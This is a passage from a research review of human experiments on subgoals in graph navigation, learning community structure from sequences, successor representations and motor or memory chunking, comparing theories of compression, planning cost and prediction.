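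The experiments on rewards are harder for both theories to explain. In one, 174 people moved around a ring of ten gold mines. The amounts of gold changed during the experiment, but mines 1–3 always paid the same as each other, as did mines 4–6 and mines 7–10. On some trials participants could dig at any mine, and on others they had to dig at a particular one. When they finally had to go from mine 6 to mine 1, 102 of the 174 (59%) took the route that crossed fewer boundaries between groups. The amounts at the mines along the way did not affect their earnings or the distance they had to travel. Grouping mines by payment would not have shortened the search for a route, or the code for a set of shortest paths. The grouping makes sense if people are compressing a description of the world that includes its rewards.

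The effect is small, though, and the theory is not the only one in which people generalize about rewards. In a pencil-and-paper experiment, 32 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read that mines usually yielded 15 grams of gold but that one had just yielded 30. Asked where they would dig next, 24 chose a mine in the same community over one outside it. Tomov and colleagues point out that several other theories predict this preference, including some in which expectations spread along the links of the map without forming clusters.

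### Comparing the theories on thirty maps

Correa and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments to separate theories that make the same predictions about bottlenecks. They drew 30 graphs at random from the 1,676 eight-state graphs with at least ten trips of three steps or more. Of the 952 people who completed the experiment online, they kept the 806 whose routes were reasonably efficient. Each person learned one graph, and each graph had data from 21 to 30 people.

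The display placed the eight locations around a circle in random order, so distance on the screen did not indicate distance on the graph. While traveling, participants could see only the links from their current location. After every four trips they saw all the links, but an icon appeared only when they moved the cursor over its location, which made it harder to photograph the map.

Each participant made 30 trips of two steps or more. In pilot studies, the locations people visited most on these trips were also the ones that the planning-cost theory and betweenness centrality favored as subgoals, so a participant could seem to confirm either theory just by naming a familiar place. To prevent this, Correa and colleagues alternated the longer trips with 30 one-step trips, called filler trials. The computer chose each filler trial to avoid the most-visited location and add visits to locations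 visited almost as often. This evened out the visits without changing which locations were useful on longer trips.

After the trips, participants answered three kinds of question with the links hidden:

- For each of ten trips, they planned a route and chose a location they would visit along the way.
- For the same ten trips in a new order, they answered "what location would you set as a subgoal?" They could click on the destination if they would not set one.
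- Once, at the end, they chose a location for instant teleportation if they were to do the task again.

The first two questions produced almost the same pattern of answers, with a correlation of 0.98 across locations. Each had a correlation of 0.58 with the teleportation question, which is noisier because each person answered it only once.

Correa and colleagues compared the theories by measuring how much better each one predicted the answers than random guessing did. Higher numbers in the table mean a better fit. The numbers can be compared within a column but not between columns, because there were ten times as many answers to the first two questions as to the third.

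| Theory or measure | Place along the way | Subgoal | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
| Shortest code | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Inferred clusters | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| Number of visits | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
| Degree centrality | 1,923 | 2,534 | 116 |
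| Planning cost, random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |
| QCut | 1,236 | 1,504 | 1 |

Betweenness centrality best predicted the answers to all three questions. Among the theories that derive subgoals from some notion of efficiency, planning cost with iterative deepening ranked first on all three, ahead of shortest codes and inferred clusters. Planning cost with a random walk predicted the answers badly, so the planning-cost theory succeeds only if it assumes a suitable search method.

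The number of visits predicted answers less well than betweenness centrality did on every question, so people were not simply naming the places they had seen most. But they could still have estimated betweenness centrality reasonably well from memory, by ignoring the one-step trips and remembering only which locations came up on longer journeys. Correa and colleagues leave open how people estimate it.

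The differences in fit are smaller than they may look in the table. Participants answered the subgoal question by choosing from seven locations, so random guessing gives each answer a probability of 14.3%. The scores correspond to an average probability (a geometric mean) for the answers people gave of 18.2% for the shortest code, 19.7% for planning cost with iterative deepening and 20.2% for betweenness centrality. These figures are low partly because the theories give each location a single rating for the whole graph, while participants were answering about particular trips.

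Correa and colleagues preregistered only one comparison, between planning cost with iterative deepening and the shortest code. Planning cost fit better, but this does not settle whether people minimize search or description length, because the shortest-code theory's score depends on how Correa and colleagues turned its regions into ratings for single locations. A different translation might have fit better. The analysis also treated every trip as equally likely, but using only trips of two steps or more, as in the longer practice trials, gave similar results.

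The wording of the questions may also have made betweenness centrality match people's answers better. If someone asked to name a place along the way picks a random location on a shortest route, the places they name most often will tend to have the highest betweenness centrality. Their answers would fit the theory even if they had no subgoals. This can't explain the answers about teleportation, which did not concern a particular trip. But a teleportation point, like a bus stop, is most useful in a central place, whether or not the person uses that place to plan.

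### Whether the answers reflect how people plan

The instructions encouraged participants to think in terms of subgoals. The tutorial explained the word using a cross-country road trip with a subgoal at the midpoint, and a message during the practice trips suggested that setting subgoals might help. Correa and colleagues think the message probably had little effect on which subgoals people chose, but concede that it may have affected whether they used subgoals at all. The midpoint example could have influenced their choices more, by leading them to look for places in the middle of a route.

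Correa and colleagues therefore compared the answers with the routes participants had taken earlier, before being asked to name a location. When participants had taken one of several equally short routes, it passed through the subgoal they later named for that trip 75.4% of the time. Choosing at random among the shortest routes would have produced 70.5%. For the question about a place along the way, the figures were 70.6% and 65.2%. The link is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to only about five percentage points. It could have been weakened by the delay of several minutes between the trips and the questions, and by participants still learning the graph while they traveled.

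Participants' routes fit the same theories as their answers did. Correa and colleagues fitted a model in which a person first picks a subgoal and then tends to choose a shortest route that passes through it. Betweenness centrality again predicted people's choices best. Among the theories based on efficiency, the best was the one based on the amount of planning needed under iterative deepening. The routes and answers together are better evidence than the answers alone, because participants chose these routes without having to name a subgoal.

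Participants also slowed down at the locations they later named as subgoals, as they would if they were planning the next part of the trip there. But Correa and colleagues did not design the experiment to measure response times, and their theory does not predict when people plan. People who more often named subgoals took shorter routes during practice, with a correlation of 0.29. Using subgoals may have helped them, or learning the graph well may have made it easier both to travel efficiently and to name a subgoal.

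A reported subgoal counts as an intention in the sense used here, but the questions can't show whether it guided the trip or the person came up with it when asked. Closing a link mid-trip would be a stronger test. A participant who was heading for the named location would look for another way to reach it, while one who was only passing through would look for another way to the destination.

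## Experiments on learning clusters from sequences

In the experiments on subgoals, participants plan trips. In another group of experiments, participants only watch or respond to a long stream of items, which a computer generates by a random walk on a hidden graph where each item is a state. If people come to treat some of the items as a group, they can't be doing so to shorten a search for routes, because they have no routes to find.

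### A stream with no local clues

Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure*, used 15 abstract images in three communities of five. Three images in each community were linked to the other four. The remaining two were linked to those three and to one image in a neighboring community, but not to each other. Every image therefore had four neighbors, each of which followed it a quarter of the time.

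This design removes a clue that listeners can use to find words in speech. One syllable usually predicts the next better within a word than at the end of one, so unlikely transitions tend to mark word boundaries. In this stream, a step into another community is just as likely as any other step from the same image, so the communities show up only over longer stretches. Three of the 30 links cross between communities, so the walk stays in one community for ten images on average.

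According to Solway and colleagues' description of the experiment, participants still marked the crossings as natural breaks in the stream. Brain scans also showed that images from the same community evoked more similar activity than images from different communities, even though Schapiro and colleagues had assigned the images to places in the graph at random.

Later studies also found traces of the communities in brain activity, but the results were mixed. In *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries* (2024), which used electrodes on the scalp, the correlation between the patterns for two items was 0.35 within a community and 0.29 across a boundary people had learned. The correlation across a boundary that was new to them was 0.31, which did not differ reliably from either. In *Incidental learning of predictive temporal context within cortical representations of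 visual shape*, 14 brain areas separated objects from different communities better than objects from the same one, and 13 did the opposite.

Many researchers had thought that people divide experience into events at moments of surprise. Schapiro and colleagues concluded that events instead form around items that predict one another, because every transition in their stream was equally surprising. But the transitions were equally surprising only to someone who knew the true probabilities, and a participant with mistaken expectations could still have been surprised at the boundaries between events.

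### Slower responses at the boundaries

People respond faster to what they expect, so researchers can use reaction times to measure expectations without asking them about groups. Kahn, Karuza and colleagues (2017), in *Network constraints on learnability of probabilistic motor sequences*, gave people five keys and showed them which one or two to press. The 15 possible combinations replaced the images in a graph of three communities. People took about 64 milliseconds (ms) longer to respond when the stream had just crossed into another community. With only 30 participants, this estimate was rough (95% confidence interval 29 to 98 ms). Lynn, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, used the same task with 173 people and found a slowing of 35 ms.

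Recency could be a simpler explanation for part of the slowing. A random walk tends to stay in one community for a while, so the items there have usually appeared recently, and people respond faster to items they have just seen. To check this, both studies also used Hamiltonian walks, which visit all 15 items before repeating any.

| Experiment | Type of walk | Extra time at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
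| Kahn and colleagues | random | 64 ms |
| Kahn and colleagues | 500 Hamiltonian trials after 1,500 random ones | 7 ms (not reliably above zero) |
| Lynn and colleagues | random | 35 ms |
| Lynn and colleagues | runs of 15 Hamiltonian trials between longer random runs | 36 ms |

The random walk just before each Hamiltonian run could still help people with the run's first few items. When Lynn and colleagues left out the trials up to the first crossing, the slowing fell to 28 ms, an effect that large having about a 4% probability of arising by chance. The slowing also weakened as people saw more Hamiltonian trials, which may help explain why Kahn and colleagues found so little of it in their long Hamiltonian run. Even in that run, the people who had slowed most at crossings during the random walk tended to slow most, with a correlation of 0.8.

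In *Process reveals structure* (Karuza, Kahn and colleagues, 2017), participants who saw Hamiltonian walks from the start didn't slow down at the boundaries. Participants slowed down if they saw random walks or walks that used every link once, which also tend to stay within a community. Adjusting for how recently and how often each image had appeared roughly halved the difference between the random and Hamiltonian groups. Schapiro and colleagues had found a similar difference in their own reaction-time data and attributed it to repetition. Karuza and colleagues argue that seeing a community's links repeatedly within a short time also helps people learn what to expect.

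The lack of slowing in Hamiltonian walks is hard to interpret, because these walks change the transition probabilities. Near the end of a community, the only item the walk can visit next may be the one across the boundary, so a person who kept track of which items had appeared would expect the crossing.

The effect does not depend on having exactly three communities. Karuza, Kahn and Bassett (2019), in *Human Sensitivity to Community Structure Is Robust to Topological Variation*, grouped 24 objects into one, two, three, four or six communities and found that the slowdown at boundaries persisted across these graphs. Communities also seem to make a whole stream easier to predict. Lynn and colleagues found that people responded 23 ms faster on the graph with communities than on a grid where each item also had four neighbors. Kahn and colleagues found that people responded 35 ms faster on the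 graph with communities than on graphs with randomly placed links.

Surprise may not explain all of the slowing at boundaries. Kahn and colleagues point out that people also slow down when they start a new chunk or switch between tasks. In the random graphs, people responded slightly more slowly to items with high betweenness centrality, once the analysis accounted for how often each item had appeared. Items at community boundaries also have high betweenness centrality, so some of the slowing there might reflect an item's position in the graph rather than the move from one community to another.

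### A learner who mixes up the order

Lynn and colleagues propose that ordinary memory errors would be enough to produce the slowing, without people having to look for communities. A learner with perfect memory could count how often each item follows each other item. The learner in their theory keeps the same counts, but sometimes misremembers the previous item and counts the new item as following one that appeared earlier. Forgetting transitions at random would not have the same effect, because it would make all the counts noisier without favoring any community.

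The theory treats accurate memory as costly. Let Δt be the number of steps by which the learner's memory is off, and let Q be a possible distribution of these errors. The learner settles on the distribution that minimizes

F(Q) = βE(Q) − S(Q)

E(Q) is the average size of the error. S(Q) is the entropy of the errors, which is zero if memory always lands on the right item and grows as errors become more varied. The number β sets how much accuracy matters relative to mental cost. The best distribution is

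P(Δt) = (1 − e^(−β)) × e^(−βΔt)

With β = 1, the learner recalls the right item 63% of the time, the one before it 23%, and the one before that 9%. With β = 0.3, the learner recalls the right item only 26% of the time.

Let A be the table of true transition probabilities. Its square, A², gives the probabilities of reaching each item in two steps, A³ in three steps, and so on. After a long stream, the learner's expectations Â are an average of these tables, weighted by how often each error occurs:

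Â = Σ P(Δt) A^(Δt+1) = (1 − e^(−β)) A (I − e^(−β)A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A graph of eight items in two communities, ABCD and EFGH, illustrates how the errors favor a community. Suppose every pair within a community is linked except A–D and E–H, and the links D–E and H–A join the two communities. Each item then has three neighbors. After D, the next item is B, C or E, each with probability one-third.

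There are nine equally likely ways to take two steps from D. One of them ends at B (D–C–B), but none ends at E. A learner who is off by one step will therefore sometimes credit D with an extra B, but never with an extra E. With larger errors included, the learner's expectations after D are as follows:

| β | B (same community) | E (other community) | A (same community, but never follows D) |
|---|---|---|---|
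| Infinite (perfect memory) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.2% | 23.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.3 | 19.6% | 15.5% | 11.2% |
| 0 (no memory for order) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At moderate error rates, the learner expects B more than E, although both follow D equally often. The learner also expects A to some extent, although A never follows D. On the graph with three communities of five, the expected probability of a step within a community can reach 1.6 times that of a step between communities. Benjamin, Fló and colleagues (2023) give a similar description of how people represent sequences of sounds in *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network*.

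Lynn and colleagues estimated β from each person's reaction times. Of 358 sequences of responses, 245 fit an intermediate value of β best, with an average of 0.30. Another 40 fit perfect memory best, and in the other 73 the person showed no knowledge of the transitions. The theory's explanation for the boundaries therefore applies to about two-thirds of the sequences. Across all the random walks, the theory predicted reaction times better than models in which people keep separate, accurate counts of what follows each item after one, two and three steps. On Hamiltonian walks, a model that counts only single steps did better than the theory once the comparison penalized extra parameters.

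In another experiment, 78 people responded to a stream of items from a ring of 15, each linked to the two nearest items on either side. The stream usually followed these links but occasionally jumped between unlinked items. People had never seen any of these jumps before, so a learner with perfect memory should be equally surprised by all of them. But people responded 28 ms more slowly to jumps between items three or four links apart than to jumps between items two links apart. The memory-error theory predicts this, because a learner who mixes up the order will sometimes associate an item with others nearby. The difference was no longer reliable when Lynn and colleagues compared only items that had appeared equally often in the last ten trials. Tomov and colleagues also reproduced the difference with their theory that people infer clusters, since longer jumps are more likely to end in a different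 cluster.

### Predicting further ahead

The same expectations can arise without memory errors. The *successor representation* is a table of how often a person can expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less. If each further step reduces the value of a visit by a factor γ, the table is

M = A + γA² + γ²A³ + ... = A(I − γA)⁻¹

If γ = e^(−β), multiplying every entry by 1 − γ gives exactly the expectations of Lynn and colleagues' learner. A person who remembers the order perfectly but predicts several steps ahead would therefore favor B over E by the same ratio, 19.6 to 15.5 when β = 0.3. Lynn and colleagues recognize this equivalence. In their theory, people try to predict the next item and make mistakes, while in the successor theory people correctly predict further ahead.

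To test for the mistakes directly, Lynn and colleagues showed people a series of letters and asked whether each matched the one that came one, two or three places earlier. Whenever someone answered yes, the researchers measured how far the letter's last appearance was from the target position. Errors became rarer with distance at roughly the exponential rate the theory predicts, with β = 0.32, close to the average from the reaction times. But people's scores on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.28, excluding anyone whose estimated β was zero or infinite in either task. A third factor, such as how much attention people paid, could also produce this weak correlation.

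*Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (2024) recorded single neurons in patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. As the patients watched a stream of images whose order followed a graph, the neurons' combined activity came to resemble the graph and reflect which images were likely to come next. The neurons also replayed stretches of the graph at high speed. Expectations that reach beyond the next image could produce this pattern, whether they came from prediction or from memory errors.

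In both accounts, expectations fade gradually with distance and have no sharp boundaries, so a person who divides the stream into events needs a further rule for where to put the breaks. Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, show how an artificial agent could do this. A clustering algorithm grouped the squares of a five-room grid by their successor predictions and recovered the rooms. The agent then learned subroutines for moving between rooms, each ending at a bottleneck state. Wientjes and Holroyd (2024), in *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, connect the same kind of prediction to how people divide a task, such as making spaghetti, into subgoals. But the participants who pressed keys in a random stream had no goal in any community, so their slower responses show only what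 they expected.

### Whether the clusters show compression

Whether communities allow a shorter description depends on what is being described. They do for Schapiro and colleagues' graph. Specifying which 30 of the 105 possible pairs have links takes about 87 bits. Specifying the three communities first takes 17 bits, after which the links take only 28 more, for a total of about 45. (These figures leave out the few bits needed to state how many links there are.)

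Each image in the stream has four equally likely successors, so a person who knows the links needs exactly 2 bits to specify each new image, and knowing the communities can't reduce this. Someone who ignores which image came before needs 3.9 bits to pick out one of 15 images. A code that reuses the same short names in each community, with extra signals for leaving one and entering the next, reduces this to about 3.0 bits. Solway and colleagues mention that researchers have found communities by compressing walks.

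Memory errors, by contrast, increase the number of bits needed to encode the stream. A code based on the expectations of a learner with β = 0.3 takes about 2.6 bits per image instead of 2. If people slow down at boundaries because they misremember the order, the slowing indicates that they predict the stream less efficiently than they could.

Lynn and colleagues' formula suggests a link with compression because, like minimum description length, it minimizes the sum of a penalty for errors and a penalty for complexity. The complexity penalty can be expressed in bits. For example, remembering exactly which of the last 16 items came just before takes 4 bits more information than having no idea which it was. On this reading, people reduce how much they remember about order, and the communities emerge as a by-product. This would be evidence for a kind of compression of what people remember about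 the past, but not that they find the shortest description of the stream or the graph.

But the letter experiment measures only the pattern of people's memory errors, so it does not show that they make errors to save effort. Suppose that whenever someone tries to recall the last item, their memory slips back one place with a fixed probability, and after each slip it may slip again with the same probability. Their errors would follow the same exponential curve, even if greater accuracy would have taken no extra effort.

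The successor representation is another way to get the same expectations without minimizing demands on memory. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity* (2025), a simulated network of neurons changed its connections according to how well it predicted its own activity. After the network trained on a stream with communities, its connections reflected them. This suggests that learning to predict can be enough to pick up the communities, although a simulation can't show that people learn the same way.

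The breaks people mark and their slower responses are therefore weak evidence for compression over prediction. Someone looking for a short description of the graph would find the communities, but so would someone who looked a few steps ahead or mixed up the order of recent items. The evidence for compression would be stronger if people also grouped items that did not tend to appear close together in time when doing so would shorten the description.

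### Work from 2025 and 2026

Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, use reaction times on individual trials to study how people might learn successor predictions. When a new item appears, people might update only the predictions for the item just before it, using what they already expect to follow the new item. A change would then take several passes to affect the predictions for items further back. Alternatively, people might keep a fading record of recent items, called an *eligibility trace*, so that each new item changes the predictions for several earlier ones at once. Graphs suit this comparison because the two methods lead to different expectations during learning.

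The comparison distinguishes methods of learning better than it distinguishes prediction from memory error. A learner with a long eligibility trace associates each new item with several earlier ones, giving less weight to those further back. Lynn and colleagues' learner forms almost the same associations because it misremembers the order of the items. Evidence for eligibility traces would therefore not show whether people form these associations because doing so helps them predict further ahead or because they are unsure of the order.

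In *Sleep strengthens successor representations of learned sequences in humans* (2026), participants learned a sequence of images, then looked at them again while electrodes recorded their brain activity. A computer program could use the activity evoked by one image to identify the category of the next image in the sequence more often than chance, but not the category of the previous one. This counts against the idea that people link neighboring images equally in both directions. It does not distinguish the successor representation from memory errors, since both produce expectations about what comes next. Both accounts also predict that people should expect the image two steps ahead to some extent. The program failed to identify that image, though the signal may have been too weak to detect.

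## Experiments on chunks in movement and memory for sequences

In the random streams described above, each item had several possible successors, so there were no fixed runs to memorize. Other researchers use sequences of key presses, arm movements or two different tones in which some runs repeat. With practice, people produce or remember some of these runs as chunks. Researchers have explained the chunks as a way to shorten the description a person keeps in memory or, without appealing to description length, as a way to respond faster or make movements easier to plan.

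### How researchers detect chunks

People respond slowly to the first item of a chunk, probably because they retrieve the whole chunk before starting it, and then respond quickly to the other items. Alamia, Solopchuk and colleagues (2016) simulated this pattern in *Non-parametric Algorithm to Isolate Chunks in Response Sequences*, using response times based on two real participants: 810 ms for the first item of a chunk, 495 ms for the chunk's other items, and 760 ms for items outside any chunk.

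Researchers also look for errors at the boundaries between chunks and compare how long people take to start long and short sequences. Long sequences take longer to start because there is more to prepare. If this difference shrinks with practice, people are probably preparing the long sequences in larger units. *Multifaceted aspects of chunking enable robust algorithms* (Acuna, Wymbs and colleagues, 2014) combines several signs of chunking.

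Rearranging a sequence is a stronger test of whether people store parts of it as units. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error to press ten pairs of buttons in the right order, and their presses fell into clusters with long gaps between them. The experimenters then cut the sequence into three segments and shuffled them. People performed the new sequence faster and more accurately when the cuts left their clusters whole than when the cuts split them. The clusters did not depend on how far the hand had to move, and they differed between people who had learned the same sequence.

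Locating the exact boundaries between chunks is harder, because the result depends on the rule used. Suppose a person's average times for six key presses are 600, 300, 420, 310, 590 and 300 ms. If a chunk starts at every press slower than 500 ms, there are two chunks, of four presses and two. If a chunk starts at every press at least 100 ms slower than the next one, there are three chunks of two.

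Methods for finding chunks differ in whether they can detect chunks that move between repetitions. Alamia and colleagues rank the response times within each repetition of a sequence, add up the ranks over a block of repetitions, and start a chunk wherever an item's total is well above the next item's. This method finds only chunks that stay in the same place throughout the block, and it needs at least four repetitions. Other methods classify each response separately, so they can find a chunk that occurs only once. Chunks often move, because people tend to break a new sequence into many short chunks and join them later.

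Alamia and colleagues compared their measure of how consistently people chunked with one from an earlier analysis, using data from 26 people learning a sequence of 16 digits. The two measures had a correlation of 0.81, but a person's chunks can appear stable under both methods even if the methods place the boundaries differently.

### Chunks that save time

*Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off* (Wu et al., 2023) proposes that chunks let people respond faster at the risk of making mistakes. In the task, a person sees one of four instructions, A, B, C or D, and presses the matching key. Someone who has stored AB as a chunk can get ready to press B as soon as A appears, but may press B by mistake if C comes next.

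Their model starts with the four single items and builds longer chunks in repeated steps:

1. It divides the sequence into the chunks it has so far and counts how often each one follows each other one.
2. It finds the pair that occurs together most often, say A and B, and tries replacing A with AB.
3. It keeps the change if this lowers the loss, L = w × RT + (1 − w) × Err.

RT is the average response time and Err is the error rate. The weight w sets how much speed matters, from 0 (only accuracy counts) to 1 (only speed counts).

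The model produces response times by running a race between the four keys. Evidence for each key starts at the logarithm of its expected probability, and the first key to reach a threshold of 1 wins. Evidence for the correct key grows by 0.5 per unit of time, and evidence for each of the others by about 0.17. Suppose C follows B 70% of the time and each of the other three items follows it 10% of the time. Without the random variation that the model adds, the race after B turns out as follows:

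| | C appears | Another item appears |
|---|---|---|
| BC not stored as a chunk | correct key after 2.7 units | correct key after 6.6 units |
| BC stored as a chunk | correct key after 2.0 units | wrong key after 6.0 units |

The chunk makes 70% of these responses faster and turns the other 30% into errors, so whether it is worth storing depends on w. The loss does not include the bits needed to store the chunks or write down the sequence. A code that treated C as certain after B could not record the cases in which something else followed. The model's chunks simplify the sequence by leaving out these exceptions, whereas the chunks in the earlier ABCD example shortened the record without losing anything.

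In the first experiment, everyone began and ended with 200 trials from a sequence with no fixed chunks. B followed A and D followed C 90% of the time, while C followed B and A followed D 70% of the time. In between, everyone completed 600 training trials. One group trained on random items, another on a random mixture of AB, C and D, and a third on a random mixture of ABC and D.

During training, Wu and colleagues counted many more AB chunks in the groups trained with AB or ABC than in the group trained on random items. This is weak evidence, because those groups saw A followed by B about 150 times, compared with about 37 times for the random group. The final trials are a better test, because all the groups then saw the same kind of sequence. From the opening trials to the final ones, the number of AB chunks rose by about seven more in the AB and ABC groups than in the random group. The number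 of ABC chunks rose by about five more in the ABC group than in the random group.

One prediction failed. People who store ABC as a chunk should press B and C at increasingly similar speeds, but the ABC group did not reliably do this more than the random group. The sample size is unclear because the researchers report excluding 20 of 142 people, but the degrees of freedom in their main tests match a sample of 142.

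In the second experiment, everyone trained on the sequence without fixed chunks. The researchers paid one group for speed and the other for accuracy. In the final trials, the researchers told both groups to be fast and accurate. The number of chunks of two or three items had risen more in the group paid for speed, as the model predicts. Compared with the accuracy group, that group had also sped up more on the common transitions than on others, so it was not just faster overall.

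The researchers left out 13 people in the speed group for being too slow and 10 in the accuracy group for making too many mistakes. These exclusions may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. The researchers also did not compare their model with many others. Still, the experiment suggests that people form chunks partly in response to what they gain from chunking, even when the sequence stays the same.

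### Chunks that make movements easier to plan

Ramkumar, Acuna and colleagues (2016), in *Chunking as the result of an efficiency computation trade-off*, explain chunks by the computation needed to plan a movement. Two monkeys used a joystick to move a cursor to five targets in a fixed order, returning to the center after each one, which made ten movements in all. The arm could either stop or carry on at each of the nine points between movements, so there were 2⁹ = 512 ways to divide the sequence into chunks.

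Planning the whole sequence at once allows the smoothest movement. But if the arm can move in N ways at each moment, there are Nᵀ possible plans for T moments, so the computation grows exponentially with the length of the chunk. Ramkumar and colleagues therefore model the computation needed to plan a chunk of n movements as eⁿ and add this up over all the chunks. The total is about 27 for ten chunks of one movement, 297 for two chunks of five, and 22,000 for a single chunk of ten.

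In Ramkumar and colleagues' theory, short chunks take less computation, which explains why an animal would divide a movement that could be continuous. Wu and colleagues explain why people join items, so in their theory longer chunks are an advantage.

The two monkeys practiced for 51 days, completing 41,865 and 28,951 trials. Their movements became smoother, and efficiency improved by about 50 to 90%. They also used fewer chunks, but never settled on performing the sequence as one chunk. On a logarithmic scale, the computation needed for planning reached only about 50 to 60% of what a single chunk would need.

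One monkey made its movements smoother for about half the training before it began using chunks that took more computation to plan. The other improved with little change in the computation needed. Ramkumar and colleagues compared the monkeys with simulated learners that became equally efficient but whose planning computation varied randomly from day to day. With such random variation, the probability of total computation as low as the monkey's was about 0.2% for one monkey and 1.2% for the other.

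The monkeys did not find the best divisions, though. Planning chunks of 3, 3, 2 and 2 movements takes as much computation as planning chunks of 2, 2, 3 and 3, but one order may allow smoother movement. The monkeys showed no preference for the smoother orders. They improved by moving more smoothly within their chunks.

The planning cost is also assumed rather than measured. It describes the computation needed for a new movement, but practice may let an animal store parts of the solution, so the real cost could fall while the calculated cost rises. The researchers put a boundary wherever the arm slowed to less than 5% of its top speed on that trial. A hand that moves straight out and back has to stop for an instant at the turn, so some boundaries may reflect the shape of the path rather than the plan.

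### Short programs for patterns of tones

In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) test description length more directly. They propose that people remember a pattern of two tones, A and B, as a short program in a mental language. The language has two basic instructions, "stay on the same tone" and "change to the other tone". A program can also repeat any group of instructions, with or without a change of tone each time, and groups can contain other groups.

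The complexity of a pattern is the length of its shortest program. Each instruction adds a fixed amount to the length, and repeating something adds a further amount for each digit in the number of repetitions. A 16-tone pattern has a complexity of 6 if it alternates single tones (ABAB), alternates pairs (AABB), or consists of eight As followed by eight Bs. The least regular 16-tone pattern in the experiments had a complexity of 23. Planton and colleagues adapted the language from earlier work on sequences of positions around an octagon, so they did not design it to fit people's memory for tones.

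In the first experiment, 28 people heard each pattern eight times and then listened for repetitions in which one tone was wrong. The researchers combined response speed and missed wrong tones into one score, in milliseconds. Across ten patterns of 16 tones, complexity correlated at 0.98 with this score and at 0.94 with people's ratings of how complex the patterns sounded. For the hardest patterns, people noticed 41% of the wrong tones.

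People can also notice a wrong tone just because it makes an unusual transition. In a pattern that always alternates, for example, two As in a row stand out. Planton and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of complexity after accounting for how surprising each wrong tone was:

| Tones in pattern | Number of patterns | Added to score per unit of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31 | 1.4 ms (not reliably above zero) |
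| 8 | 35 | 10.8 ms |
| 12 | 12 | 24.2 ms |
| 16 | 10 | 52.2 ms |

This fits the idea that people compress only what they can't easily remember as it is, since six tones are within the usual limits of short-term memory. The effect of complexity also appeared when people watched patterns of eight colored images. Remembering the pattern doesn't explain all of the effect, because people hearing complex 16-tone patterns were also slower to notice a completely new third tone, which they could have recognized without knowing the pattern. That slowdown was about a tenth as large, and may occur because complex patterns take more attention.

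Planton and colleagues then compared their measure with others, using the results for 88 patterns of tones. Lower numbers in the table mean a better fit. All the comparisons account for surprise.

| Measure | What makes a pattern complex | Distance from best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program that keeps runs whole | a long program, without splitting runs of the same tone | 0 |
| Shortest program | a long program | 34 |
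| Change complexity | many changes, counted within stretches of every length | 161 |
| Subsymmetries | few stretches that are the same backward | 249 |
| Entropy | pairs of neighboring tones that are hard to predict | 292 |
| Chunk complexity | many or long runs of the same tone | 299 |
| Lempel–Ziv | many new stretches, counted as some file-compression software does | 302 |

The measures that best fit people's performance used programs that keep adjacent identical tones together, even when a shorter program exists. For example, the shortest program for ABBAAB has a complexity of 5 and treats the sequence as AB, BA, AB, which splits the adjacent Bs and the adjacent As. A program that keeps them together has a complexity of 9. People seem to group identical tones first and then look for a short description of the groups. This is evidence that they compress, but also that they miss some of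 the shortest descriptions.

Planton and colleagues introduced the rule about runs after a 12-tone pattern, ABBAABABBAAB, was harder than its shortest program predicted. They then tested the rule partly on the same data, so it needs testing on new data. They also chose the longer patterns by hand, and acknowledge that a different selection might favor another measure. However, their two program measures also fit best for the patterns of six and eight tones alone, where they had tested every suitable pattern. The shortest program and change complexity predicted each pattern's average score almost equally well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.81.

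Evidence that people compress what they remember also comes from vision. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes an experiment by Brady and colleagues in which people saw four circles, each with two colored rings, and had to recall one of the colors. Some pairs of colors appeared together more often than others. People recalled colors from the common pairs better, and the estimated number of colors they could remember rose during the experiment. A common pair of colors takes fewer bits to specify than a rare one, whereas Sidney Smith's method of renaming binary digits did not shorten their description.

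### Frequency, movement and instructions

People can also speed up within a run without storing it as a unit, because they have learned what usually comes next. In *Tracking human skill learning with a hierarchical Bayesian sequence model*, Éltető, Nemeth and colleagues (2022) analyzed data from 25 people who pressed keys to match cues in four positions. Every second cue followed a fixed cycle, and the cues in between were random. The participants did more than 2,000 trials a week for most of ten weeks, but none could describe the pattern afterward.

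Because of the cycle, some runs of three cues were much more common than others. By the eighth week, people responded about 33 ms faster to random cues that completed a common run than to those that completed a rare one. Someone who knew the real rule would have found both kinds of cue equally unpredictable.

In Éltető and colleagues' model, people predict each cue from how often it has followed the previous one, two, three or more cues. They rely more on longer histories when these have proved useful, and gradually forget old examples. The model predicted response times well, though a simpler one that used only the frequencies of three-cue runs did about as well overall. The researchers call any run of neighboring items a chunk, but people in their model don't have to retrieve a chunk as a unit.

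Wu and colleagues concede that this kind of learning could explain much of their first experiment, but they argue that it can't explain the second, where both groups trained on the same kind of sequence. It also doesn't easily explain the results for the ten pairs of buttons. Their order never changed, so each press was completely predictable from those before it, yet people paused in different places.

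Response times depend partly on the movements required. Éltető and colleagues found that people responded more slowly when the next cue was farther from the last one and faster when it appeared in the same place. Their model estimated these effects together with what people had learned, so that it could separate the two. Without such a correction, a researcher could mistake a slow response caused by an awkward movement for the start of a chunk.

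Instructions also affect how people chunk a sequence. In experiments that Ramkumar and colleagues review, people who knew the sequence explicitly grouped the locations they had to reach, while those who learned it without noticing grouped the movements. A person may therefore have two sets of chunk boundaries for the same sequence.

### Switching between sequences

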